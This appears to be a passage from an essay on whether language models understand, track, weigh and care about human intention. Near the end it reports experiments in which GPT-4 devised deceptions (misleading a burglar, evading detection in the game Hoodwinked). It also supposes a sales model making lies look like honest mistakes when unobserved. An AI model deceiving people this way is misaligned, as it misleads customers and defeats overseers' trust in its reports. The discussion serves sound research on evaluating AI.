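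Comparing intention to addition is misleading in one respect, however. The sum of two numbers is the same whoever works it out, but human practice largely settles what counts as intentional. Suppose a man keeps pumping water he knows is poisoned into a house because he wants his pay. A model with a general rule that people intend only what they are trying to bring about would classify the poisoning as unintentional. Another model might count every foreseen result as intended. Both would agree with people on most everyday cases, and nothing like arithmetic could show which was mistaken. A model needn't think as people do to grasp the human concept, but it must classify actions as intentional or unintentional roughly as they do, including in cases that nobody has tested.

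### Four grades of grasping intention

"Does the model understand intention?" can mean at least four things.

The least demanding standard for grasping a concept is using the word correctly. A model can define "intention", distinguish it from desire and give a good example. Block's hypothetical machine, which only looks up stored replies, could do this too, so correct use shows little about anything else.

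A model *tracks* intention if its answers change when a person's aim changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. It should do this even in unfamiliar settings and when the text never mentions intention. For example, it should use what Cindy knew about Valerie's cocktail to work out what Cindy was trying to do, and use the things a person leaves in a drawer to work out what that person is looking for. GPT-4o fell short because its inferences about desires hardly carried over from fruit to films.

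*Weighing* intention means letting it affect a judgement. A model that identifies Cindy's action as an honest mistake should judge her less harshly than if she had meant to get Valerie drunk. Several models identified such facts but gave them little weight.

A model *cares* about intention if intention governs what the model itself does. If Valerie asks such a model to order her drink, it makes sure the drink has no alcohol to keep her from harm, and it would do so even if she could never find out.

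*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes judging from caring. It describes moral competence as the ability to identify morally relevant considerations and judge them appropriately. In a stronger sense, moral competence also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and the paper holds that current models lack this stronger form. It adds that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. A model might excuse Cindy's mistake when playing a forgiving friend and condemn it when playing someone who judges only by results. Such a model could weigh intention without having a settled view of how much intention matters.

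Success at one of these grades doesn't guarantee success at another, even a lower one, so each needs its own test. For example, an assistant can care about Valerie and still misread what she wants.

### What learning from human text could provide

Many people hope that models trained on human writing will pick up human concepts. Developers could then tell a model not to deceive or deliberately harm anyone, without having to define those words for every situation.

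One reason for optimism, according to Kosinski, is that human language is full of descriptions of mental states. A model that has to make sense of "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy" would benefit from understanding that people's beliefs differ from each other's and from the facts. Language seems to help people in this way too, since those with very little exposure to it acquire theory of mind late. Hu and colleagues mention a possible experiment comparing models trained on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe". Researchers could do the same with "on purpose" and "by accident".

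For this hope to be realized, models need to track intention, not just use the word correctly, because they have to apply an instruction not to deceive to the right acts in situations its writers never imagined. A model that will also assess complaints or decide how to respond to a suspicious request needs to weigh intention sensibly. Text could plausibly teach both skills, since novels, court judgments and advice columns contain many examples of people working out what somebody meant and how much to blame them.

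Whether text could teach a model to care is much less clear. The same writing describes fraudsters and bullies as well as kind people, and a model has to understand them all to predict text well. Learning why honest people keep their promises doesn't give a model the same reasons to keep its own.

Understanding other minds also makes deception easier. To deceive someone on purpose, one has to know that the person can hold a false belief and plan to cause it. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which a burglar asks where a valuable object is. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to another room, while an older GPT-3 model failed at deception even in simple scenarios. In the game Hoodwinked, GPT-4 players who had committed a murder got away with it more often than players run by smaller models. Neither result shows bad intentions, since misleading a burglar is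 arguably right and the game calls for deception. But both show that a model can use this ability for whatever purpose it is pursuing. Kosinski likewise expects machines that track people's states of mind to be better at both giving advice and manipulation.

A good grasp of intention would also help a deceiver, because someone who knows what separates a lie from an honest mistake knows how to make a lie look like a mistake. Nina, the shop assistant, might guess what the manufacturer's warning about water says and leave it unopened so that she can later claim she didn't know. A model selling phones could do something similar and still correctly answer every question about what Nina intended and how much she was to blame. To learn whether the model cares, researchers would have to watch what it does when it could gain by deceiving a customer and has no reason to expect anyone to check.
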